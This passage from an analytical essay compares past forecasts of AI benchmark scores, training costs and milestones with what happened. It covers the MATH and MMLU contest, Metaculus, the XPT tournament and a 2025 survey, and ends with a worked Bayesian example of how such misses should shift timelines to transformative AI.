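He then extrapolated from the trend. The record had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, which he calculated as 2.9 points a month. (The rate was closer to 2.7, but the error changes his estimate by only about a point.) Another year at 2.9 points a month would have brought the score to 85%. Since progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a jump, he assumed the score would rise at 60% of that rate and again got 71%.

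He chose 60% of the old speed after he had already arrived at 71% another way, so the agreement between the two methods offers little reassurance. At 40% of the old speed the forecast would have been 64%, and at 80% it would have been 78%. Nothing in the data favoured one of these speeds over the others, and the "trend" consisted of two points.

Steinhardt next estimated the chance of a year without much progress. He counted six language models since the start of 2019 that had set broad new records, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of none in a year is e^(−λ), which is 18% for a rate of 1.7. He guessed a rate of 1.1 for papers aimed specifically at mathematics, which gives 33%. If the two were independent, the chance of neither would be 6%. He doubled this to 12% because a slow year for one would probably be slow for the other,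 and because the makers of a new language model might not test it on MATH.

His first blend of all this had a median of 71%, with 12% of the probability below 55%. The Metaculus median was 74%, so he raised his own to 73% and stretched the upper tail a little. The result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his final forecast. It would have fallen at about the 47th percentile of the first blend, so deferring to the crowd made his forecast slightly worse, though one result isn't enough to judge whether such deference is a good habit.

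For MMLU the group relied more on the trend, because the benchmark had a steadier history. They put past progress at 1.2 points a month and assumed it would continue at three-quarters of that speed, for a gain of 10.8 points over the year. The starting point mattered most. Adding the gain to the official record of 67.5% gave 78%, while Steinhardt added it to the combined 74.2% and got 85%. He thought there was a 65% chance that somebody would build a model with the strengths of both Chinchilla and Minerva. After allowing for smaller improvements and an 18% chance of no new record-setting language model, he settled on 82%, and the result fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast. If he had started from 67.5%, even the full 1.2 points a month would have left him below 82% and further from the result.

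The reasoning behind his MATH forecast held up less well than the median did. The largest single item in it was a better way to choose among attempts, which arrived but did not count. Training a model on its own correct solutions seems to have made up the difference. He had allowed for better chain-of-thought, but was mostly thinking of changes in how people use a finished model. His forecast was therefore close partly because two errors of about 8 points cancelled out. He also forgot that later models would train on more text, and that a new record-holder could be worse than the old one in some respect. This one had less mathematical training.

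Steinhardt called it a bit sketchy to forecast scores whose eligibility he would judge. His judgment made little difference here, because counting the excluded score of 78.2% would have moved the result from the 41st percentile of his forecast to about the 64th, which is no less respectable.

### How much better Metaculus was

Metaculus opened its MATH question on 4 July 2022, days after Minerva's release, and 60 people had forecast on it by the time it closed three years later. Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd first, slightly ahead of himself, followed by the tournament groups discussed below and then Hypermind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats that Metaculus and Steinhardt were the best calibrated and that Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress the most.

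Two results are weak evidence that Steinhardt's forecasts were calibrated. They fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, which was a little lucky, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see two independent results both land in the middle half only one time in four. Steinhardt had also moved his MATH forecast towards the Metaculus median, so the two successes are weaker evidence of his own judgement than two successes with unaided forecasts would be.

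Metaculus's later forecasts of the same score were worse. According to Metaculus, its last MATH forecast before resolution had a median of 76.3%, with half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was 69.6%, below that range, so forecasters who had seen the first miss overshot. Another year of news had moved the median about 2 points in the wrong direction. Uncertainty about the rules may have contributed. If the last forecasts date from June 2023, forecasters could have read the paper by Lightman and colleagues, which contained both the 69.6% and a 78.2% figure, without knowing that Steinhardt would exclude the higher one.

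### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT tested more people and selected them for their forecasting record or their expertise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts, some in AI and the rest in fields such as biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, participants joined teams, argued with one another in writing, and answered each numerical question with five points of a distribution, from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

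The forecasters registered an initial forecast and a final one, typically in July and October 2022. Minerva was released close to the first deadline, so some initial forecasts may have been made after it. The AI experts' initial forecasts for MATH in 2024 were much higher than the superforecasters', perhaps only because the experts had heard about Minerva.

By October the superforecasters had raised their MATH forecast sharply. Steinhardt compared their final forecast with the one on Metaculus in August 2023, when the Metaculus crowd's median for MATH in 2024 was 88.9%. The crowd gave about a 25% chance to a score above the superforecasters' 95th percentile and about a 15% chance to one above the AI experts' 95th percentile, which was 95%. The superforecasters' new 95th percentile must therefore have been between 89% and 95%, up from 55% in the initial round.

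At least one participant had also drawn a general lesson from the 2021 contest. After citing the miss on MATH, this person wrote, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress". The final forecasts were still low. The AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, but Barnett's question resolved at 94.8%, just below the experts' 95th percentile.

### What probability they gave to the outcomes

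In 2025 the institute reported the probability each group had given to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The third benchmark, QuALITY, tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
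| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the Olympiad row, participants forecast the year in which an AI system would first reach gold-medal standard. The figures are the chances they gave to that happening as early as it did, in July 2025.

The benchmark rows are harder to interpret, because a smooth forecast curve gives practically no probability to any exact score. "The achieved outcome" therefore has to mean a range of scores, most naturally all those at least as high as the actual record. On that reading, the MATH result was at the superforecasters' 91st percentile and the experts' 79th, and all six benchmark results were inside the groups' 90% intervals. The superforecasters' MMLU figure fits this reading well. Steinhardt's comparison puts their 95th percentile at about 90%, and the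 record passed 90%, so the figure should be near 5%. The experts' MATH figure fits less well, since a result just under their 95th percentile should have had a probability of little more than 5%, but the institute gives 21.4%. The institute may have averaged the individual probabilities, and a few experts who expected nearly perfect scores could then account for the difference.

The deadline is also uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute announced on social media that participants had predicted the records "by June 2025", but Steinhardt, who went through the questions in 2023, said they were about 2024 and 2030. The June 2025 date probably comes from when the institute scored the forecasts, since its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The discrepancy matters little for MATH, where scores had little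 room left to rise after the start of 2025.

In every row, the experts gave the outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised all four together. The evidence for the experts' view of AI is therefore closer in strength to one of these ratios than to their product, which is about 65 to 1.

The experts' advantage may not reflect any special insight into AI either. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the median expert expected 0.60 million tonnes a year, the median superforecaster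 expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. People who work on a technology may expect more of it than outsiders do, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the technology does well. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### The cost of the largest training run

XPT participants forecast the cost of the computing used in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median for 2024 as $35 million, but by 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run to date was already higher. Such an underestimate of laboratories' spending is harder to explain away than a surprising test score, which can always be blamed on the test.

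Many participants started from their estimate of current costs, about $10 million, and applied a modest multiplier. They argued that costs had been stable for several years, that large companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. Those who forecast higher figures started from what companies could afford, or from the cost of past national projects, and considered how quickly spending might approach that level.

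According to analyses available at the time, the cost of the largest training runs was doubling about every six months. At that rate, a cost of $10 million in mid-2022 would reach $35 million, the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024, in eleven months and about $320 million by the end of 2024. The superforecasters had some reason to doubt that such growth could last, but their median implied that it was about to stop almost completely. They expected spending to double only every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, reaching about $300 million.

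*Language models surprised us*, which Piper co-drafted for Planned Obsolescence in 2023, reports that superforecasters and experts both expected the largest training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. The post predicted that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader of the post found in the tournament's full report that the experts had started with much higher forecasts and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters had raised theirs a little. Judging by the error for 2024, the experts had revised their forecasts in the wrong direction.

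Some AI timelines also depend directly on spending forecasts. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a model of when somebody could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, and gave 2050 as her median date. Hadshar replaced Cotra's figures for chip prices, spending and training efficiency with the superforecasters', and the implied median moved to about 2090. The slow spending growth the superforecasters predicted was the largest single cause of the change.

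### Simple rules and long-run beliefs

In 2025 the institute scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and most of those 38 were not about benchmarks. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Every group was far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

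Individual participants still failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

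A no-change rule in the summer of 2022 would have forecast 50.3% on MATH and 67.5% on MMLU, much less accurate than the superforecasters' final forecasts. The accuracy of a trend rule depends on the benchmark and the scale. The MATH trend passes 100% in early 2024 if measured in percentage points, which is impossible, and reaches 99.3% by the end of 2024 if measured in log-odds, which is too high.

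For MMLU, the same rule in log-odds does very well. The record for models shown a few solved examples rose from GPT-3's 43.9% in July 2020 to Chinchilla's 67.5% in March 2022, a gain of 0.98 in log-odds over 20 months. Another 33 months at that pace gives 91% for the end of 2024. A median forecast based on this extrapolation would have been slightly above the superforecasters' 95th percentile. The right scale is easier to choose in hindsight, and two points make a thin trend, but Steinhardt's forecast for 2023 had relied on much the same history.

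The organisers had hoped the short-run questions would show whether superforecasters' or domain experts' views of the distant future deserve more trust. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the domain experts' median was 3%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a median arrival date for "advanced AI" of 2060 among 32 to 34 superforecasters and 2046 among 23 or 24 experts.

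The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that accuracy and long-run judgement are unrelated, because the comparison had little chance of finding a link. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts only for the long run. Their short-run forecasts were roughly the same as those of other participants, so the results could not show which group was more accurate.

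The long-run answers were also inconsistent. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the experts gave a 16% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 10% chance that it would do so by 2100. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.75% and 3%. The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which will test both groups more directly. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

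## Asking whether AI forecasts are usually too low

People still discuss the 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU because they were badly wrong. People rarely write about benchmarks on which scores rose as expected, and few accounts of the forecasting contest mention that the score on adversarial CIFAR-10 fell short of its forecast. Knowing how less famous forecasts turned out helps in judging whether the MATH and MMLU misses are typical of AI forecasting.

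### How fame distorts the sample

Suppose a perfectly calibrated crowd makes 200 forecasts. On average, ten results will land above its 95th percentile and ten below its 5th. Journalists hear about most of the ten unexpected advances because companies announce them, but companies don't announce scores that stay flat. If journalists report eight of the advances and one of the disappointments, readers will see eight large underestimates and one large overestimate, and conclude that the crowd is biased toward forecasting too low.

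*Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an essay on Metaculus, ran into this problem. It starts from a tweet by Miles Brundage of OpenAI naming several tasks that had once been very hard for AI, and compares each with what Metaculus forecasters had expected. Programs that write code arrived sooner than the crowd predicted. So did a victory over a professional StarCraft player in January 2019, which the crowd thought was still six months away. The results in protein folding and poker were not clearly surprising.

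But a list of solved tasks leaves out every task on which progress came late. The author added some unsolved tasks, including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. AI systems still had not met the standard in the forecasting question about that game two and a half years after the crowd's predicted date.

Questions that ask when something will happen can mislead in the same way, even if nobody picks them for their fame, because the early arrivals resolve first. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found that six of the seven resolved date questions about AI had resolved earlier than the crowd expected. He then looked at all 41 date questions, most of which were still open. The crowd had given eleven of them at least a 25% chance of resolving by then. Even using the lowest probability in each of his bands, about six of the eleven should have resolved, but four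 had. Three of the other 30 had also resolved, but this is hard to interpret because the crowd's chances for those ranged from almost nothing to 25%. The full set therefore gave much less evidence of early arrivals than the resolved questions alone.

The 2021 contest is less vulnerable to this kind of selection. Steinhardt's group chose the benchmarks before anyone knew the results, and Steinhardt reported all four that resolved in June 2022. If a crowd's forecasts were calibrated, two of four results would seldom land above its 95th percentile, though two such results would almost certainly turn up in a pool of 200 forecasts. Readers may still have heard of this contest only because its results were dramatic, but there were probably few similar contests to choose from.

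### The record on Metaculus

The rest of Dillon's 64 questions are a fairer sample, because they resolved on fixed dates whatever happened. For each question, he took the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way through the question's life, before the answer became obvious.

Forty-one questions asked whether some development would happen by a given date, typically within a few months. The crowd's probabilities implied that 17 or 18 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. Some of the rest failed to happen for mundane reasons. In one case nobody seemed to have tried to raise the score, and in another a team met the question's technical conditions but not its requirement to submit the work to a journal.

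If the probabilities were right and the questions independent, the chance of so few developments happening was 2.5%. Dillon called this only weak evidence that the crowd expected too much progress. One slow year can prevent many developments at once, and the chance rises to 25% if the calculation uses the more cautious 25th-percentile forecasts instead of the median.

The other 16 questions asked for a number, such as how many papers researchers would publish on a topic. Eight results were on the fast side of the forecast and eight on the slow side, so the crowd erred equally often in both directions. But it was much too sure of its numbers. Only two results fell in the middle half of its distribution, where about eight should have. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would do that badly about once in 500 tries.

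In March 2023, *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) calculated an average Brier score of 0.230 for the crowd on 33 resolved yes-or-no questions in the site's artificial intelligence category. Metaculus's own figures were 0.237 for the category and 0.126 for all subjects. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, only slightly worse than the crowd's score on AI. Metaculus replied that the category was too narrow. On a wider set of 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, the crowd scored 0.207, and a perfectly calibrated crowd would do worse than that nearly a quarter of the time. On 88 numeric questions, the crowd clearly beat a forecast that spread probability evenly over the possible answers.

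This dispute was about accuracy, and a Brier score does not measure whether a crowd expects too little progress or too much. A forecast of 30% for something that happens gets the same penalty, 0.49, as a forecast of 70% for something that does not. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions since 2018, but this tally also does not separate predictions that were too bold from those that were too timid.

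Open Philanthropy's study is more useful here because it tested whether results tended to fall above or below the forecasts. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 111 questions that the foundation had commissioned, with prizes for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly. For each of these, he found the result's percentile in Metaculus's combined forecast at the time the question closed. If forecasts are unbiased, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the results across all 69 questions were compatible with that.

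The spread was even because errors in different categories cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated progress in computing hardware and the number of new papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that. *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?* (Hobbhahn, 2022) had earlier judged accuracy decent on 22 questions of the same four kinds, but the same split could easily be hidden in that overall judgment.

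The tournament is good independent evidence that people underestimate benchmark results, because nobody chose its questions for their results. Prieto also did not think its largest misses depended on a paper that appeared a day before the deadline, as the 2022 MATH result did. The tournament's evidence of overestimation is less relevant to AI. One hardware measure covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends partly on conference dates. Prieto's significance tests treat the questions as independent, although one strong model can raise scores on several benchmarks.

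None of these studies reports how many of its questions concerned language models. Prieto's benchmarks covered text and images, and some of the largest surprises came from each, so his results do not show whether forecasters did worse on language than on vision. The studies also share many questions, so they cannot count as separate confirmations.

### Cotra's case that experts were surprised

In the 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence that Piper co-drafted, Ajeya Cotra argued that recent progress in language models had surprised most experts. Besides the forecasting contests, she cited two surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that asks machine-learning experts when AI will reach various milestones.

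According to Cotra, the experts who answered in 2016 were reasonably well calibrated overall, but they expected progress on language and programming to come later than it did, and progress in games and robotics to come sooner. Prieto's tournament also had a good average despite errors in opposite directions. Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) supports Cotra's claim about overall calibration. Levermore calculated that the experts had expected nine milestones by early 2023, and he judged that ten had happened. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, which would have worsened to 0.27 if every forecast had been 1.5 times sooner and to 0.26 if every forecast had been 1.5 times later.

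The other survey took place in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The experts thought AI was years away from writing an essay for a high-school history class, or from beating an expert at answering factual questions that anyone could look up. Cotra judges that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months of the survey. This is her strongest evidence after the contests, because the experts gave their dates in advance. But she picked these examples from a longer list after seeing what the new models could do, and people can disagree about whether an essay is good enough.

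Cotra also quoted experts who described their surprise afterwards. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told a Senate hearing that ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. Academics had told Cotra similar things in private. These accounts are weak evidence of how common the surprise was, since experts who expected something like ChatGPT have less reason to mention it, and reporters have less reason to quote them.

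Cotra's claim and Dillon's results are compatible, because she was writing about language models in 2022 and 2023, while his data end in July 2021 and cover every kind of AI question. Prieto's benchmark results support her claim, but the rest of his study and the 2016 survey are evidence against extending it to all AI forecasts.

### Forecasts for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, asking people to forecast AI developments in the coming year. After filtering, it had 421 respondents, most of whom had heard of it on social media or through AI Digest's newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so as a group they already expected fast progress.

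Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results. The last column below gives the result minus the forecast in log-odds, as in the earlier tables for MATH and MMLU.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
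| Cybench: hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld: everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |

(On RE-Bench, 1 is the score of an expert's reference solution, and a system can exceed it.)

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The Cybench forecast missed by the most, with a gap more than twice the 0.45 gap for MMLU in June 2022. The 80% credible intervals that individual respondents gave for benchmark scores were also well calibrated, containing the result about 81% of the time.

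The overall median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, 40%, was accurate partly by luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24%, twelve times the previous record. People who answered before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and their median was below the score o3 had reached before 2025 began. Those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high. The overall median was accurate because it combined the two groups.

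The Cybench miss was partly due to an outdated starting point. The survey gave the best score as 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with an OpenAI model. If respondents had started from 45% and expected the same gain, they would have forecast 72%, halving the error. Many respondents also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

Respondents expected a single system to solve 88% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than the 87% solved collectively by the many models Epoch AI has run on it. Other forecasters who expected rapid progress also forecast too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Cotra, who finished third in the AI Digest survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts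 had been too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

The same respondents did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was also out of date. Applying the growth they expected to a better estimate of $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which is still far too low. Their forecast for public opinion was too high. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

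They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high". In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues thought this question could no longer be resolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes.

### Forecasts for 2026 and after

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025 that asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

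The 2030 forecast was probably too low, since GPT-5.2 reached it around the start of 2026. But the score is only a very rough measure of the error, and it doesn't establish a miss as large as the one on MATH. As a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. The best models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five about 5% of the time, and the record is the best score among many models, which makes a lucky result more likely.

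The same panel has forecast results on tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by how long a human expert would need for the software tasks they can complete. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts of when a system will succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. It is too early to score these forecasts, but the order of the first two groups is the reverse of that in the XPT, where the experts expected more benchmark progress than the superforecasters.

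Cotra has already scored some of her forecasts for 2026. In January she listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her review on Planned Obsolescence, gives their status as of 13 August. AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. They could probably also produce a simple story game from a one-paragraph request, but they were far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

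One of the harder tasks was writing a paper fit for a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but some people who replied to Cotra doubted that the systems could explain the work well enough to write the paper unaided. She still considered AI to have in effect outperformed the forecast.

Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but a simple count is closer to her forecast. Her probabilities implied about five successes by the end of the year, or three by mid-August at a steady rate. By then, between two and four had happened, depending on how strictly one counts. The choice of tasks may also favor AI. Cotra notes that she chose them partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make a task easier for AI. She also had two AI models help with the scoring.

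### Where forecasts run low

Sorting the cases by type of question gives a clearer picture than an overall average.

| Question | Forecasters | Time ahead | Result compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, 2023 tournament study | Metaculus crowd | Months to about 2 years | Mostly higher |
| MATH and MMLU, 2021 contest | Hypermind crowd | 10 to 22 months | Much higher |
| Vision benchmarks, 2021 contest | Hypermind crowd | 10 months | One slightly higher, one slightly lower |
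| Benchmarks, XPT | Superforecasters and experts | 2 to 3 years | Higher |
| Five benchmarks, 2025 | People expecting fast progress | 1 year | Two close, two higher, one lower |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Expert panel | About 1 year | Higher |
| Language milestones | AI researchers | Several years | Sooner |
| Games and robotics milestones | AI researchers | Several years | Later |
| Yes-or-no developments, to 2021 | Metaculus crowd | Mostly a few months | Fewer happened |
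| Hardware and paper counts | Metaculus crowd | Months to about 2 years | Lower |
| AI companies' revenue, 2025 | People expecting fast progress | 1 year | Almost double |
| Public concern, 2025 | People expecting fast progress | 1 year | Lower |

Forecasts are most consistently too low when they concern benchmark scores and come from general crowds or from experts who were not recruited from an audience that already expected fast progress. The AI Digest respondents came much closer, and the most bullish forecasters sometimes overshot. Within the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly higher on benchmark forecasts than those who expected them by 2030, but chance could easily explain the difference.

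The effect of how far ahead people forecast is harder to isolate. Prieto found that accuracy did not change with the time between a question's closing and its resolution, but few of his questions looked more than two years ahead. Dillon's yes-or-no questions covered a few months, and progress on them was slower than forecasters expected, while most of the large underestimates covered a year or more. Longer forecasts may be more likely to miss fast growth, or yes-or-no questions may encourage people to expect that the event will happen. We cannot distinguish between these explanations using these cases, because very few of the short forecasts concerned benchmarks and few of the long ones were yes-or-no questions.

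Forecasts about money missed in both directions. Forecasters in Prieto's older tournament slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but XPT participants badly underestimated the cost of training runs, and the AI Digest respondents underestimated AI revenue by almost half. Prieto's indicators included the share prices of whole technology companies, which depend on much besides AI, while training costs and AI revenue were growing several-fold a year. Raising every AI forecast would have improved the forecasts of training costs and revenue, but worsened those on hardware, robotics and public opinion.

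## Working out how far a miss should move a timeline

Forecasts of benchmark scores have underestimated progress more consistently than other forecasts about AI. Inferring a date for transformative AI from the scores takes several more steps, and people who agree about the scores can disagree at each one. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, a talk to a workshop on mathematical reasoning, Steinhardt (2022) set out to discuss what people should and shouldn't conclude from the MATH result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, helps separate the justified conclusions from the unjustified ones.

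### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, used the rule in reverse, working back from her change in probability to the ratio it implied. She had raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which raises the odds from 0.18 to 0.54. Everything she had learned and reconsidered in two years must therefore have been about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The benchmark misses were one item among many, and she counted them as some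 reason to expect earlier dates but was "pretty unsure how much".

A result that looked almost impossible under the old forecast does not necessarily have a large likelihood ratio. It is evidence for faster progress only if it was more likely under faster progress than under the other explanations. If an explanation with no bearing on the timeline made the result just as likely, that explanation will account for much of the surprise.

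### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers. A forecaster considers three explanations for a MATH score of 50% or more in June 2022: AI progress is generally faster than she thought, the test was easier than she thought, or her old view was right and the score was a fluke.

| | AI progress is faster | The test was easier | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the results | 20% | 30% | 50% |
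| Chance of the MATH result | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Product of the two | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| Probability after MATH | 38.1% | 57.1% | 4.8% |
| Chance of the MMLU result | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability after both | 78.7% | 19.7% | 1.6% |

The three products add up to 0.105, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities after the MATH result. The probability of her old view falls from 50% to about 5%, but most of the lost probability goes to the easier-test explanation.

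Suppose that faster progress implies a median of 15 years until transformative AI, and that each of the other explanations implies 30. Before the results, the weighted average is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 30 = 27 years. After MATH it is 24.3 years, so a result that had a 1% chance under her old view has brought the date forward by less than three years.

The MMLU result moves the timeline much further, to 18.2 years, although the miss was smaller. An easy mathematics test does not explain a high score on MMLU's 57 subjects, so the result is six times as likely under faster progress as under either alternative.

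Averaging the medians only approximates the median of the combined distribution, but the difference is small here. If each explanation implies a constant yearly chance of arrival, the combined median falls from 25.9 years to 22.7 and then to 17.1.

### When both misses share a cause

The second step assumed that the two results were independent once the forecaster knew which explanation was right. They may not have been, because the same entrants forecast both tests through the same restrictive website, and the ten months before the deadline produced an unusual number of record-setting language models. One unusually productive year could have raised both scores without making progress over the next 30 years any faster.

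One way to allow for this is to assign a probability, *s*, that whatever caused the MATH result was bound to produce the MMLU result too. The chance of the MMLU result, given the MATH result, is then *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.3 under faster progress and *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.05 under the alternatives.

| Chance of a shared cause | Likelihood ratio for MMLU | Faster progress after both | Average | Years taken off by MMLU |
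|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 79% | 18.2 years | 6.1 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 61% | 20.8 years | 3.4 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 50% | 22.4 years | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 43% | 23.5 years | 0.8 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 38% | 24.3 years | 0 |

Even a 10% chance of a shared cause removes almost half of the second step. The MMLU result had only a 5% chance under the alternatives, so a small chance that a shared cause guaranteed it makes a big difference.

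The right value for the real misses is probably well above zero, because forecasters seem to have underestimated general language models by about the same amount on both tests. But the causes were only partly shared, since Minerva's mathematical training and voting played no part in Chinchilla's result. The 2023 MMLU result is a better second piece of evidence, because a busy 2022 cannot explain a large gain the following year. But both 2023 records came from GPT-4, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as two independent surprises either.

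### Changing the other inputs

The next table changes one assumption at a time and treats the misses as independent again.

| Change | Before | After MATH | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 years | 24.3 | 18.2 |
| She never considers an easier test, and "neither" gets 80% | 27.0 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| "Neither" gives the MATH result a chance of 1 in 10,000 | 27.0 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| "Neither" gives it a chance of 1 in 10 | 27.0 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
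| Faster progress starts at 10%, "neither" at 60% | 28.5 | 26.5 | 20.3 |
| The alternatives give the MMLU result 0.15 | 27.0 | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| Faster progress implies 25 years instead of 15 | 29.0 | 28.1 | 26.1 |

If the old view had made the MATH result a hundred times less probable, the timeline would shorten by only another three or four months, because that view had already lost nearly all its probability. Whether the crowd's curve put the odds at one in a hundred or one in a million therefore makes almost no difference to timelines.

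Ignoring the possibility that the test was easier than expected has a far larger effect. The MATH result then shortens the timeline by 9.5 years instead of 2.7. People make this calculation, usually without writing it down, when they go straight from "forecasters were badly wrong" to "AI is coming much sooner". There is a fairly good case for taking the rival explanation seriously, since much of MATH was routine, but the case is weaker for later years, when models solved the hard problems as well.

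The calculation should also include the contest's two other results. Faster AI progress in general should have raised scores on images too, but the adversarial CIFAR-10 score fell short of its forecast. If the probability of that shortfall was 0.3 under faster progress and 0.5 under the alternatives (again made-up numbers), the probability of faster progress drops from 79% to 69%, and the average rises from 18.2 years to 19.7. A forecaster can avoid this drop by redefining the first explanation as faster progress in language models, but she then has to say how much closer language models alone would bring transformative AI.

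### Deciding on the update in advance

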